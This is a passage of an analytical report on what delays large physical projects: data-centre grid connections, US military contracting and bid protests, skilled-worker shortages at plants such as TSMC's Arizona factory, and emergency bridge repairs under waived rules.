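In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large users. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional operators it regulates to justify their rules or propose new ones, and it took no action outside their regions, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The orders themselves did not change any operator's rules. The aim was to handle requests for power within 90 days, compared with years under some current processes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power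 grid hook-ups for AI data centers*.

All six operators had filed proposals by the start of December. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) says PJM would study new power plants and large users together in one 12-month process. PJM told FERC this should be twice as fast as its current process, but a year is still four times the 90-day aim. PJM expects to accept the first requests in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first studies would therefore finish around the end of 2028, more than three years after the Energy Department's request.

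FERC may also reject the new proposal. In October 2026 it turned down most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have cut power to some large users that had not brought matching new power plants. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

Several of the new proposals apply the Texas idea to customers. A data centre in PJM's region could connect sooner if it agreed to cut its power use within five minutes when told to. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after the first failure to comply and end it after the second. In the Great Plains, the Southwest Power Pool already offers a temporary service that lasts up to seven years while the customer waits for a firm supply. Such offers are easier to accept for an owner who can pause some computing or switch to batteries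 and generators than for a hospital.

### The Texas pause

Texas tried to screen large users before studying their connection requests. A 2025 state law requires users of 75 megawatts or more to make a financial commitment, show that they control a site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. To enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study, most had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt data centre, by 24 July 2026.

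By then the queue had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres, while ERCOT's record demand was 91 gigawatts. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, according to POWER magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to start drawing power.

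Much of the queue was unlikely to become demand. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects with 66 gigawatts of demand in its top category and 158 projects with 128 gigawatts in a second one. It excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from the study. Having so many unlikely projects in the queue makes it hard to plan for the ones that will get built.

National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause in grid connection approvals had ended. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present the results a week later, but if approvals then resume, they may not continue for long. Gina Hinojosa, who won November's election for governor, has promised a moratorium on data centres, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

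The pause has so far lasted four months. It has delayed a finished data centre that was ready for power in August by the full four months, but it may not delay one that still needs two years of construction, because the connection could still be ready before the building is.

### Generating power on site

Some owners avoid the queue by producing their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. A Texas data centre that runs entirely on its own generators and never connects to ERCOT may fall outside the August order, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). In Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without ERCOT's approval.

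An owner who generates power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but has to wait for generators, for a fuel supply if they are gas turbines, and normally for an air permit. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, and it did not resume until mid-November. A Texas developer who still needed one of those permits could not have avoided the delay by generating power on site.

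Most owners also want a grid connection, as backup or as the main supply later. PJM wants to limit how much on-site generation they can subtract when calculating their demand on the grid. Holland & Knight describes a limit of 50 megawatts, with some exemptions. A 300-megawatt data centre with 250 megawatts of its own generation would then count as a 250-megawatt customer instead of a 50-megawatt one, because the grid might have to supply it if its generators failed. The owner could still start early on its own power, but would need far more grid capacity for full backup.

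## How long does a government take to sign a contract?

A company can order generators for a data centre as soon as it agrees on a price with a supplier. To buy the same generators for its bases, an army usually has to justify the need, get money from the legislature, invite bids and let losing bidders object. These rules are meant to get taxpayers a fair price and to stop officials from favouring their friends.

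Suppose the US Army wants to buy $300 million worth of generators under a new contract.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Officers describe what the generators must do, and senior officials approve the description | Months, sometimes years |
| Budget | The Army requests the money and Congress votes on it | About two years, if the Army has no money it can already use |
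| Planning | Officials study the market and decide how to buy | Varies, and can overlap with the budget |
| Bids, evaluation and award | Companies make offers, and officials compare them, negotiate and sign | 322 days |
| Protest | A losing bidder objects, and work usually stops | Up to 100 days |

For new Defense Department contracts of at least $250 million, the median time from the call for bids to the award is 322 days. If a losing bidder protests and the case takes the full 100 days, the supplier starts about 14 months after the call for bids. The steps before the call for bids can take even longer, but the official data don't include them.

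### From the call for bids to the signature

The US Department of Defense calls the time from the call for bids to the signature *procurement administrative lead time*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied it in *Defense Contracts* (2024). The study covers about 235,000 contracts and orders from fiscal years 2019 to 2022, each worth more than $250,000.

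| Value | Median for a new stand-alone contract | Median for an order under an existing contract |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to $10 million | 90 days | 18 days |
| $10 million to $50 million | 132 days | 76 days |
| $50 million to $250 million | 213 days | 134 days |
| $250 million or more | 322 days | 129 days |

The overall median award time fell from 41 to 32 days over the four years, while the median for purchases of $50 million or more rose from 185 to 255. The overall figure mostly reflects small orders, so it is a poor guide to the purchases that matter for building a factory or a fleet. Award times also vary widely among large purchases. An earlier GAO study of 129 weapon contracts, described by HSToday, found award times from less than a month to more than four years.

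Orders are faster because the two sides have already agreed on general terms. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, issued almost 90 percent of its orders on the day it asked for an offer, often using automation. But the agency took a median of 161 days to set up a framework contract for future orders.

Buying without competition doesn't reliably save time. In fiscal year 2022, new stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more took a median of 262 days with competition and 207 without. A year earlier, the contracts without competition took longer, with a median of 268 days against 235. Officials still have to examine the offer and negotiate a price, and a sole supplier has less reason to compromise.

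Software could probably shorten the work on documents, but nobody knows by how much. The department built a tracker to record 12 milestones for contracts above $250 million, including the technical evaluation, the audit, and the management approvals before and after negotiation. GAO found that many gaps in the data limited the tracker's usefulness. The department therefore can't easily tell whether a typical large contract spends most of its 322 days with auditors, negotiators or managers.

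### When a losing bidder objects

A losing bidder can file a *bid protest*, which asks the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the award. If the bidder files soon enough, the winner has to stop work until GAO decides. The deadline is usually ten days after the award or five days after a required debriefing, where officials explain why the bidder lost. GAO has to decide within 100 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests*. The agency can let work continue during the protest if urgent and compelling circumstances don't permit waiting, or if continuing is in the best interests of the United States.

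GAO met the 100-day limit in every case in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, except where a government shutdown extended the deadline. GAO closed for 43 days in October and November 2025, and it added up to 43 days to the deadlines of the 249 cases then open. A contract in one of those cases could be on hold for up to 143 days.

A second protest starts a new stay. In a case published by FindLaw, the government awarded a contract in August 2022 to a company that mainly serves the national stockpile of medical supplies. After protests and new bids, the same company won the contract twice more, the last time in October 2023. Three weeks later a rival protested again, which started another stay of up to 100 days. The court's ruling also made it easier to challenge a decision to override a stay. According to the National Law Review, a protester now only has to show that the override was arbitrary, and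 doesn't have to meet the stricter test for an injunction.

A protester can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, before or after trying GAO. That court has no 100-day limit, but filing there does not automatically stop the work.

Protests affect few purchases. GAO received 1,658 cases across the whole government in fiscal year 2022, when the Defense Department alone made about 57,000 awards above $250,000. Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,587 cases in fiscal year 2026. GAO upheld only 43 of the 412 protests it decided on the merits, the lowest rate in records going back to 2001. But protesters got some relief in about half of all cases, mostly because agencies agreed to correct something before GAO ruled. The risk of a protest also gives officials a reason to spend longer documenting their decisions, as the risk of an environmental lawsuit does.

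The stay keeps a bad award from becoming too expensive to undo. In a case described by GAO (2025), the Air Force bought satellite terminals that lacked a certificate it had told bidders was required. A losing bidder won its protest in December 2024, but it had filed too late for a stay, so the chosen supplier had already been working for months. The Air Force refused to reconsider the award because changing suppliers would cost too much and take too long.

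### Faster ways to buy

| Route | What officials can skip | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | Most federal purchasing regulations, including many accounting and pricing rules | Mostly for research, prototypes and production that follows a successful prototype |
| Urgent purchase | Open competition, and a written justification before the award | The need must be unusual and compelling, and the contract should normally last no more than a year |
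| Contract without a settled price | Agreement on price and terms before work starts | The two sides should normally settle them within 180 days |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Much of the usual approval process for weapon programs | The program should finish within five years |

Officials could combine these routes by choosing a generator maker without open competition and signing a *letter contract*, a short preliminary contract that lets work start before price and terms are settled. Wartime governments used such contracts in the 1940s. Signing after 30 days instead of 322 could save more than nine months. It would save less if the maker then had to wait for engines.

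The company may run up costs while the price is still open. Its bargaining position also improves as the work proceeds, because the government would lose time by switching to another company. GAO reported in 2007 that the Defense Department had missed the 180-day limit in 60 percent of the 77 such contracts GAO examined.

Other transaction agreements attract companies that don't want to change their accounting systems for one government customer. They also get less outside review. GAO generally considers only whether an agency was entitled to use such an agreement, not whether it chose the right company.

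### Armoured vehicles for Iraq

In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast from a roadside bomb. The Marine Corps bought Humvees with extra armour instead. Commanders in Iraq asked again in May and July 2006, and the Marine Corps invited bids that November.

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First urgent request to call for bids | February 2005 to November 2006 | 21 months |
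| Call for bids to contracts with nine companies | November 2006 to January 2007 | Under 3 months |
| Contracts to about 1,500 vehicles in Iraq | January to December 2007 | 11 months |

The longest wait was for a decision to buy the vehicles in large numbers, and signing the contracts took the least time. Many officers considered the vehicles too heavy and too expensive for a war they expected to end soon. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the department's highest priority. He later said that a newspaper article the month before had drawn his attention to them. In 2008 the Defense Department's inspector general criticised the Marine Corps for failing to act on the 2005 request.

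A more persuasive advocate in 2005 might therefore have saved a year or more. Manufacturers might still have needed part of that time to expand production, because few American companies made such vehicles.

Production became the main limit once Gates decided. The department bought proven designs from several companies at once and ordered vehicles before it had finished testing them. It gave the program priority for scarce materials, paid to expand steel and tyre production, and relaxed a restriction on foreign armour steel. Government workers in Charleston, South Carolina, fitted radios and other equipment, eventually to as many as 50 vehicles a day.

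The department eventually bought about 27,000 vehicles for more than $40 billion. Testing and production overlapped, so some vehicles needed changes after they left the factory. Buying several models also complicated repairs and the supply of spare parts. Many vehicles were too heavy for Afghanistan's roads, and in 2009 the department ordered a lighter type. The inspector general found that the Marine Corps had not properly checked whether the original prices were reasonable. As the wars wound down, the military scrapped or gave away thousands of vehicles.

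Some of that waste came from the size of the order rather than the speed of the contracts. A slower purchase might have produced a better vehicle, but soldiers would have spent longer in less protected ones.

### Vaccine contracts in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government ordered vaccines before it knew which would work.

| Company | First large US order | Doses ordered | US authorization |
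|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | May 2020 | 300 million | Never |
| Novavax | July 2020 | 100 million | July 2022 |
| Pfizer | July 2020 | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | July 2020 | 100 million | Never |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 2020 | 100 million | February 2021 |
| Moderna | August 2020 | 100 million | December 2020 |

The government used other transaction agreements for several of these orders, including Pfizer's. Pfizer would receive $1.95 billion only if it delivered an authorized vaccine. Other companies got money earlier to expand production. In April, Moderna received a federal award of up to $483 million to help pay for development and larger-scale manufacturing. Army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the government gave some of the companies' orders priority with suppliers.

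Moderna signed its purchase contract on 11 August 2020, received authorization on 18 December and had shipped 100 million doses to the government by 29 March 2021, 230 days after signing. If it had waited for authorization before starting, and had then needed the same 230 days, it would have finished in early August 2021, about four months later. The early order may have saved less time than that, because Moderna had already begun expanding production and might have continued at its own risk.

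The contracts did not hold up the trials. Moderna and Pfizer began their final trials on 27 July, two weeks before Moderna signed its purchase contract. After authorization, production became the main limit on supply. By the end of January 2021 the government had released about 64 million doses, less than a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March.

The largest manufacturing failure came from a quick order under an old contract. In June 2020 the health department used a $628 million order under a 2012 agreement to reserve space at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant. Workers there contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. Congressional investigators later found that quality failures at Emergent had led to the destruction of almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. Reserving the space quickly was of little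 use because the plant lacked enough trained staff and proper quality control.

Signing quickly also reduced oversight. Pfizer's agreement left out the government's usual rights over inventions made with federal money. Pfizer had paid for its own vaccine research, so the case for those rights was weaker than it was for Moderna. The public saw the agreements only later, with parts blacked out.

### Why weapons take 12 years

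Signing the contract is a small part of the wait for a new weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programs are now expected to take just over 12 years on average from program start to the first usable equipment. The 43 programs that had reached this point took an average of 11 years. Another 17 are expected to take about 12.4 years. GAO expects the average to rise because six badly delayed programs do not yet have new dates.

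The median wait for a large contract, 322 days, is about 8 percent of a 132-month program. By Amdahl's law, removing one such wait from the critical path would make the program about 1.09 times as fast, and removing three consecutive waits would make it about 1.3 times as fast. GAO attributes delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes.

The middle tier route is further evidence that engineering is often the main limit. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technology. Of those 18, eight are still on the route, and seven of them need more development before they can supply anything usable. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an existing aircraft, entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years.

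The Trump administration is changing both the purchasing rules and the way the Defense Department runs its programs. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, to remove most requirements not set by statute. Officials published new text during 2025 and let agencies use it through temporary exceptions to the old rules. The Defense Department began using it in February 2026. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, is planned for later. The rewrite can't repeal the automatic stay, because Congress put it in a statute.

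In November 2025 the Defense Department published a strategy for buying weapons faster, which proposes managing related programs together and exploring a new route for urgent needs. Congress supported parts of it in its latest annual defence law and encouraged the department to buy more commercial products. GAO expects the law to have lasting effects, but says the department struggled to carry out earlier reforms. Most programs it surveyed reported problems with their purchasing staff and said they were not replacing people who had left.

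Signing a contract faster matters most when the product already exists. The Army used an other transaction agreement to hire Microsoft in 2018 to develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and a second agreement of the same kind for production in 2021. In June 2026 GAO reported that the program had not yet delivered a headset ready for operations, after three attempts over eight years.

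## How long does it take to recruit and train a workforce?

A supplier can have a signed contract and still lack the people to carry it out, as Emergent's vaccine plant did in 2020. An employer who needs a particular skill has to find workers, get them to the site, obtain any legally required permission and teach them what they don't know.

| Step | What takes the time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
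| Finding people | Searching, interviewing, notice periods at old jobs | Higher pay |
| Moving and housing them | Travel, leases, building temporary housing | Money for relocation and rent |
| Clearing or licensing them | Background checks, exams, visas | More examiners, or a change in the rules |
| Training them | Practice under supervision | Simpler tasks, better teaching |

These steps can overlap. Suppose an engineer needs two months to leave an old job and move, eight months to get a security clearance, and six months of training. Done one after another, these steps take 16 months. If the training can run alongside the clearance, the total falls to 10 months.

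### Electricians, reactor operators and security clearances

An electrician's apprenticeship in the US takes four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Texas requires 8,000 hours under a master electrician for a journeyman's licence, the usual licence for a fully trained electrician. That takes almost four years at 40 hours a week, or about two years and seven months at 60.

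Better teaching would shorten a four-year apprenticeship only slightly. Federal apprenticeship standards recommend at least 144 hours of instruction a year, or 576 over four years. Software that taught all of it instantly would remove less than 7 percent of the total hours, and perhaps no calendar time, since many apprentices attend classes in the evening. But apprentices do useful work from the start, so a builder benefits before the four years are up.

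Reactor operators take about as long to train. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance generally calls for three years of power plant experience, and the licensing course commonly takes another 18 months to two years. A licence covers a particular plant, so an experienced operator who changes plants needs further training and a new licence. For a new reactor, much of this training can slip without delaying the project, because operators can practise on a simulator during construction. An owner who wants to restart a closed reactor quickly has less time to train them.

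A 2004 law set a target of processing the fastest 90 percent of security clearance applications in an average of 60 days. In 2025 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of the background checks, took about eight months for the fastest 90 percent of top secret cases. Some people can start work earlier on an interim clearance.

### TSMC's factory in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building a factory in Phoenix in April 2021. Chairman Mark Liu announced in the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that production would be delayed until 2025. He blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory, and said TSMC was sending technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

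Arizona's unions disputed this. Four days later, a local union of pipefitters, plumbers and welders started a petition against visas for the foreign workers, who it said would number more than 500. Nearly 12,000 people were already working on the site, according to Manufacturing Dive. Aaron Butler, head of the state's council of construction unions, wrote that its members had built Intel's chip factories for 40 years and had supplied every hour of labour TSMC requested. He accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. A representative of the electricians' union told The American Prospect that TSMC had itself caused a shortage by abruptly ending incentive pay and then restoring it.

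TSMC wanted visas, and the unions wanted jobs and a formal agreement before the government paid out subsidies. But their main claims don't contradict each other, because the unions could have supplied all the hours TSMC asked for without having enough people who knew its particular machines.

TSMC and the unions reached an agreement in December 2023, after months of talks. TSMC agreed to develop training programs with the unions and share safety records, but kept the option of using foreign specialists. According to Construction Dive, one of the quarterly meetings each year would include a forecast of how many workers the company would need. The unions had 3,000 members on site, about a quarter of the construction workforce, according to Bloomberg (2023).

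| When TSMC gave the date | Start of production |
|---|---|
| Before July 2023 | Late 2024 |
| July 2023 | 2025 |
| October 2023 | First half of 2025 |
| Actual result | Fourth quarter of 2024 |

The factory therefore opened at about the time TSMC originally targeted, according to Fortune (2023). Tom's Hardware gives that target as early 2024, which would make the factory most of a year late. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says production started "earlier than scheduled", which is true of the revised schedule. The imported technicians may have made up the lost time, or the 2023 forecast may have been too cautious. Either way, the announced delay is a poor measure of how much the shortage delayed the factory.

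TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that the company's Arizona factory had taken at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan. His reasons included permits, gaps in the supply chain and a shortage of skilled workers, according to Lee's report for Reuters. TSMC had brought half of its construction workers from Texas and paid for their moves and housing. The same month, NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Call for Federal Action* (2025) cited news reports that about half the workers at the plant had come from Taiwan. Both figures could be right if the second includes people who run the factory.

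In June 2025 Wei was still worried about a shortage of workers. He had told President Trump that it would make completing another $100 billion of building in Arizona within five years "very, very difficult", according to Fortune (2025). But TSMC has now moved the start of the second factory from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reports. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei added $100 billion to the Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. The finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks to expansion, but he was talking about suppliers of chipmaking tools, so his remark doesn't show that the labour shortage is over. Wei also said that a new chip technology takes five to seven years from development to full production, and a company that plans so far ahead has time to train many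 of its workers before it needs them.

### The raid in Georgia

Hyundai and LG Energy Solution relied on technicians from South Korea to set up their battery plant near Savannah, Georgia. On 4 September 2025, immigration agents arrested 475 people there, more than 300 of them Koreans. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Opening of Georgia EV battery plant to be delayed after ICE raid* (2025) reports that the Koreans were installing and testing specialised machinery, and that the work had reached the test-run stage. The government accused the Koreans of working illegally, and most of them flew home a week later.

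Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected a delay of at least two to three months because the company had to fill the jobs and "for the most part, those people are not in the US" (TopAuto, *Hyundai takes a big hit*). Hyundai filled them largely by bringing the same people back. In February 2026, Muñoz said that most of the detained workers had received new visas and were helping to finish the plant (도, 2026, *한인 300명 구금 사태 나왔던 현대차-LG엔솔 배터리 공장, 이달 가동 준비*).

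The plant was ready to open in April 2026. Muñoz claimed in Semafor's *Hyundai-LG opening battery plant after US ICE raid causes monthslong delays* (2026) that his company had caught up and was "launching on time". That is hard to check because reports differ on the original opening date. Just after the raid, the newspaper gave it as early 2026, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hyundai battery plant in Georgia set to open months after ICE raid* (2026) gives it as late 2025. The plant was probably delayed by between a few weeks and about half a year. The delay didn't stop Hyundai's car factory next door, which was buying batteries from another plant in Georgia.

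A year after the raid, Korean companies were sending fewer workers and hiring more locally, but still struggled to find people with the right skills. Kang explains in *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid* (2026) that the United States still has no visa specifically for technicians on short assignments. Companies often use business visas or visa-free entry, which allow some training and servicing of equipment but not ordinary employment. At a new factory, one technician may install a machine, test it and train its operators in the same week. Other visas often take too long to get for a short job.

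### Electricians for data centres

US government figures can't show how many electricians data centres lack, because employment surveys classify electricians by their employer's industry, and the contractors who wire data centres also wire hospitals and offices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of electricians would grow by 9 percent from 2024 to 2034, with about 81,000 openings a year. Many of these openings arise because electricians retire or change occupation, and they indicate a shortage only if they go unfilled.

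Trade associations often estimate worker shortages from planned construction. These estimates can be far too high for data centres, because many announced projects, including many of those waiting to connect to the Texas grid, will probably never be built.

A local shortage can still be severe. A rural county might have 300 electricians when a data centre needs 1,000 for two years. New apprentices can't qualify before the building is finished, so the builder has to bring in electricians from elsewhere or find a way to use fewer.

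### Ways to shorten training, and their costs

Builders can split a skilled job into simple ones. A newcomer can learn to pull cable or mount brackets within weeks, and a licensed electrician can make the connections and check the work. Shipyards trained newcomers this way during the Second World War. But supervising newcomers takes up skilled workers' time. Suppose a contractor with 100 experienced electricians adds 100 trainees, who each do half as much work as an electrician and take up a fifth of an electrician's time. The electricians then do the work of 80 and the trainees the work of 50, so doubling the workforce raises output by only 30 percent. The trainees also learn a narrow task that may be of little use on their next job.

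Prefabrication moves work from the construction site to a factory, which can assemble a whole electrical room and deliver it by truck. The factory can employ the same people year after year, close to their homes, and fewer workers have to move to the site. But the owner has to settle the design earlier, and a mistake repeated in fifty identical rooms is expensive to correct.

A single project can recruit electricians quickly by raising pay. If their wages make up $60 million of the cost of a $1 billion data centre, raising them by half adds only 3 percent to the total. The owner may be willing to pay that to open a few months sooner. In the short run, though, most of these electricians come from other projects, so a hospital or a block of flats may be delayed. Higher pay increases the total number of electricians only as it attracts apprentices and they complete their training.

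Imported crews already have the skills, but the employer pays for their travel and housing and risks opposition like that TSMC met, or a raid like the one that stopped work in Georgia. A different visa, such as the one NABTU argued TSMC should have used, might reduce the legal risk but add another wait while the Labor Department checks whether Americans are available. If the crews leave without training anyone, the next factory will have the same shortage.

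### Could AI direction raise physical output tenfold?

AI might shorten training by telling workers what to do as they work. In their rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI system gives each one specific advice. The AI would also coordinate large projects and improve how whole factories run. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace human labour.

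| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x | Studies in which the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3x | Studies in which top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2x | People whose desk jobs AI has taken over switch to physical work |

Multiplied together, these make 12, which the two round down to about ten.

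The first factor requires AI to raise the average worker to a level that about one in 700 reaches today, assuming performance follows a bell curve. Advice could help a lot where workers lack knowledge, as with TSMC's equipment, provided somebody has recorded what the experts know. It helps less with strength or dexterity. A faster electrician may also have to wait for the plumber, and advice doesn't reduce the 8,000 hours that Texas requires. Davidson and Hadshar reply in part that AI might make workers better than today's best.

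The second factor probably overlaps with the first, since some firms are more productive because they employ better workers. TSMC's experience also suggests that good management is hard to move, since the company is one of the world's best chipmakers and still took at least twice as long to build in Arizona as at home. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at a company that builds chip factories, told TechSpot that Taiwan is faster mainly because of experience. Builders there can work from much less detailed drawings. If he is right, AI that supplied that experience might close much of the gap, though builders would still need permits and suppliers.

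For the third factor, consider a country where 40 percent of workers do manual jobs. To double that number, two-thirds of everyone else would have to switch, including many nurses and teachers. They would also need tools. A common textbook formula for output is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is machinery and buildings, L is labour, and A stands for everything else that affects productivity. With the same machinery, doubling L multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponents describe a whole economy and would differ between industries, but the gain would usually be less than double until the new workers had equipment.

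Multiplying the low ends of the two studied ranges by 1.5 for extra workers gives 1.6 × 1.7 × 1.5, or about four. The high ends, with a doubling from extra workers, give about 14. The overlap between the first two factors would lower both results. For building new factories, Davidson and Hadshar use a range of two to four. They call the sixfold gain implied by the first two factors aggressive because factories are hard to build quickly. In the earlier example of a project with six years of approvals and four of building, building four times as fast would cut the total from ten years to seven.

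Workers would also have to accept constant monitoring, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that higher productivity might mean less freedom for workers. At TSMC's site, a much less intrusive agreement on training and safety took months to negotiate.

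## How much time did waived rules save in emergencies?

When a busy bridge collapses, most people agree on what to build and where, and the government can quickly find money and waive rules. A *waiver* is a lawful decision to suspend a requirement for a particular project or emergency. Advocates of faster building often cite emergency repairs as evidence that ordinary rules waste years. Judging that claim requires separating the effect of the waiver from everything else that changed at the same time.

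| Crossing | Collapse | Builder chosen | Reopening | Rules waived or shortened | Push for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica Freeway, Los Angeles | 17 January 1994 | 5 February 1994 | 12 April 1994 | State bidding and environmental rules | $14.8 million bonus |
| I-35W, Minneapolis | 1 August 2007 | 8 October 2007 | 18 September 2008 | Few, mostly through existing exemptions | Bonus of up to $27 million |
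| Polcevera viaduct, Genoa | 14 August 2018 | 18 December 2018 | 3 August 2020 | Almost all law except criminal and EU law | Work around the clock |
| I-95, Philadelphia | 11 June 2023 | 11 June 2023 | 23 June 2023 (temporary road), May 2024 (bridge) | State bidding and contracting rules | Work around the clock, overtime |
| Key Bridge, Baltimore | 26 March 2024 | August 2024, with a new builder due in spring 2027 | End of 2030 (goal) | Environmental review, through an existing exemption | Design and foundation work overlap |

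### Bonuses in Los Angeles and Minneapolis

After the Northridge earthquake brought down parts of the Santa Monica Freeway, Governor Pete Wilson suspended state contracting and environmental rules. The state invited a few contractors to bid and chose C.C. Myers 19 days after the earthquake. The contract allowed 140 days and paid $200,000 for each day saved. Myers ran crews day and night and finished in 66 days, earning a bonus almost as large as the bid of about $15 million.

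If ordinary bidding had taken four months and construction the full 140 days allowed, the freeway would have reopened after 120 + 140 = 260 days instead of 85. Of the 175 days saved, 101 came before the contract and could be credited to the waiver. The other 74 came from faster work, which the bonus paid for. Without an emergency, the state might also have allowed more than 140 days for construction, which would make the waiver's share of the saving smaller.

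Minnesota replaced the I-35W bridge in 414 days while suspending few rules. It hired one team to design and build the bridge, so work could start before the drawings were complete. The winning team, Flatiron-Manson, asked for the highest price but got the best technical score. Two losing bidders protested, and the state rejected their protests before signing the contract. Two taxpayers also sued, but no judge stopped the work, so the lawsuit didn't delay the bridge. The state's supreme court upheld the award in 2010, two years after the bridge opened.

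### An exemption that already existed

The 2.2 years that a typical environmental impact statement took in 2024 is the wrong comparison for these American projects. Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), rebuilding a damaged bridge normally needs neither an impact statement nor an assessment if the president declares an emergency, or if a governor does and the transportation secretary agrees. The new bridge must stay largely within the old site and design, but upgrades to meet current standards are allowed. Work must also start within two years, according to the Nebraska Department of Transportation's *Minor Categorical Exclusion for Emergency Repair Projects*.

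This exemption is a standing rule, so officials don't have to issue a new waiver for each disaster. The Federal Register (2012) shows that the rules already exempted emergency repairs before officials widened the exemption to cover more rebuilding. Even without an emergency, replacing a bridge on its old site rarely needs a full impact statement. Interior's 14- and 28-day procedures, by contrast, can apply to entirely new projects.

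### I-95 in 12 days

A gasoline tanker caught fire under I-95 in Philadelphia on a Sunday morning, and the northbound bridge above it collapsed. *The Collapse of I-95* (Buckley, Filshill and Abazi, 2025) describes the repair day by day from the perspectives of the contractor, a supplier and Pennsylvania's transportation department, PennDOT.

| June 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | Officials and two contractors agree by mid-morning who will demolish the bridge and who will rebuild the road, and demolition begins |
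| 12 | Governor Josh Shapiro signs an emergency proclamation at noon and predicts in the evening that a temporary road will take about three months |
| 14 | The state formally hires Buckley & Company to rebuild the road |
| 16 | The other contractor finishes most of the demolition |
| 17 | Crews start filling the gap at full pace and finish about three-quarters of it by evening |
| 21–22 | Crews pave the road between spells of rain |
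| 23 | Six lanes open at noon |

The proclamation waived bidding and contracting procedures and released $7 million (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Proclamation of Disaster Emergency*). But demolition had started the day before, at noon according to Buckley or at about 3 p.m. according to Construction Magazine. Hill International (2026), which managed construction for PennDOT nearby, explains that the state used crews already under contract, so it did not need to seek bids for new ones. Hill has an interest in praising a project it worked on, but the dates support its account. The waiver may have mattered more for Buckley's contract, which also covered the permanent bridge.

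Shapiro had already waived the rules when he predicted three months, so the waiver can't explain why the road opened after 12 days. The choice of design explains more. The first official forecast was "a number of months" for a complete rebuild, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro, Shapiro Administration Officials, City of Philadelphia, and SEPTA Provide Update*. Engineers instead filled the gap with about 8,000 cubic yards of foamed glass and paved over it. The glass is about 85 percent lighter than ordinary fill, so it was less likely to crush the sewers underneath. An engineering firm designed the concrete median barriers and a supplier made and delivered them, all within four days. When rain threatened to delay the lane markings, a racetrack lent the state a jet dryer.

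The permanent bridge took until May 2024. Steel girders for such a bridge normally take nine to twelve months to make and deliver, but the manufacturer prioritized this order and delivered them in under three. Crews worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, except on major holidays. The federal government promised to cover the cost, and ENR's *Emergency Repairs* reports that a first payment of $3 million was about a tenth of the expected total.

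Legislators also agreed on the project. The state senate voted 50–0 to extend the emergency, according to Senator Jimmy Dillon (2023). The emergency still nearly expired, because the proclamation could last only 21 days without the legislature's approval, the two chambers had passed different extensions, and members were about to leave for the Fourth of July holiday. Keystone Newsroom reports that a House committee had to hold an emergency meeting before the extension could pass.

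### A commissioner for Genoa

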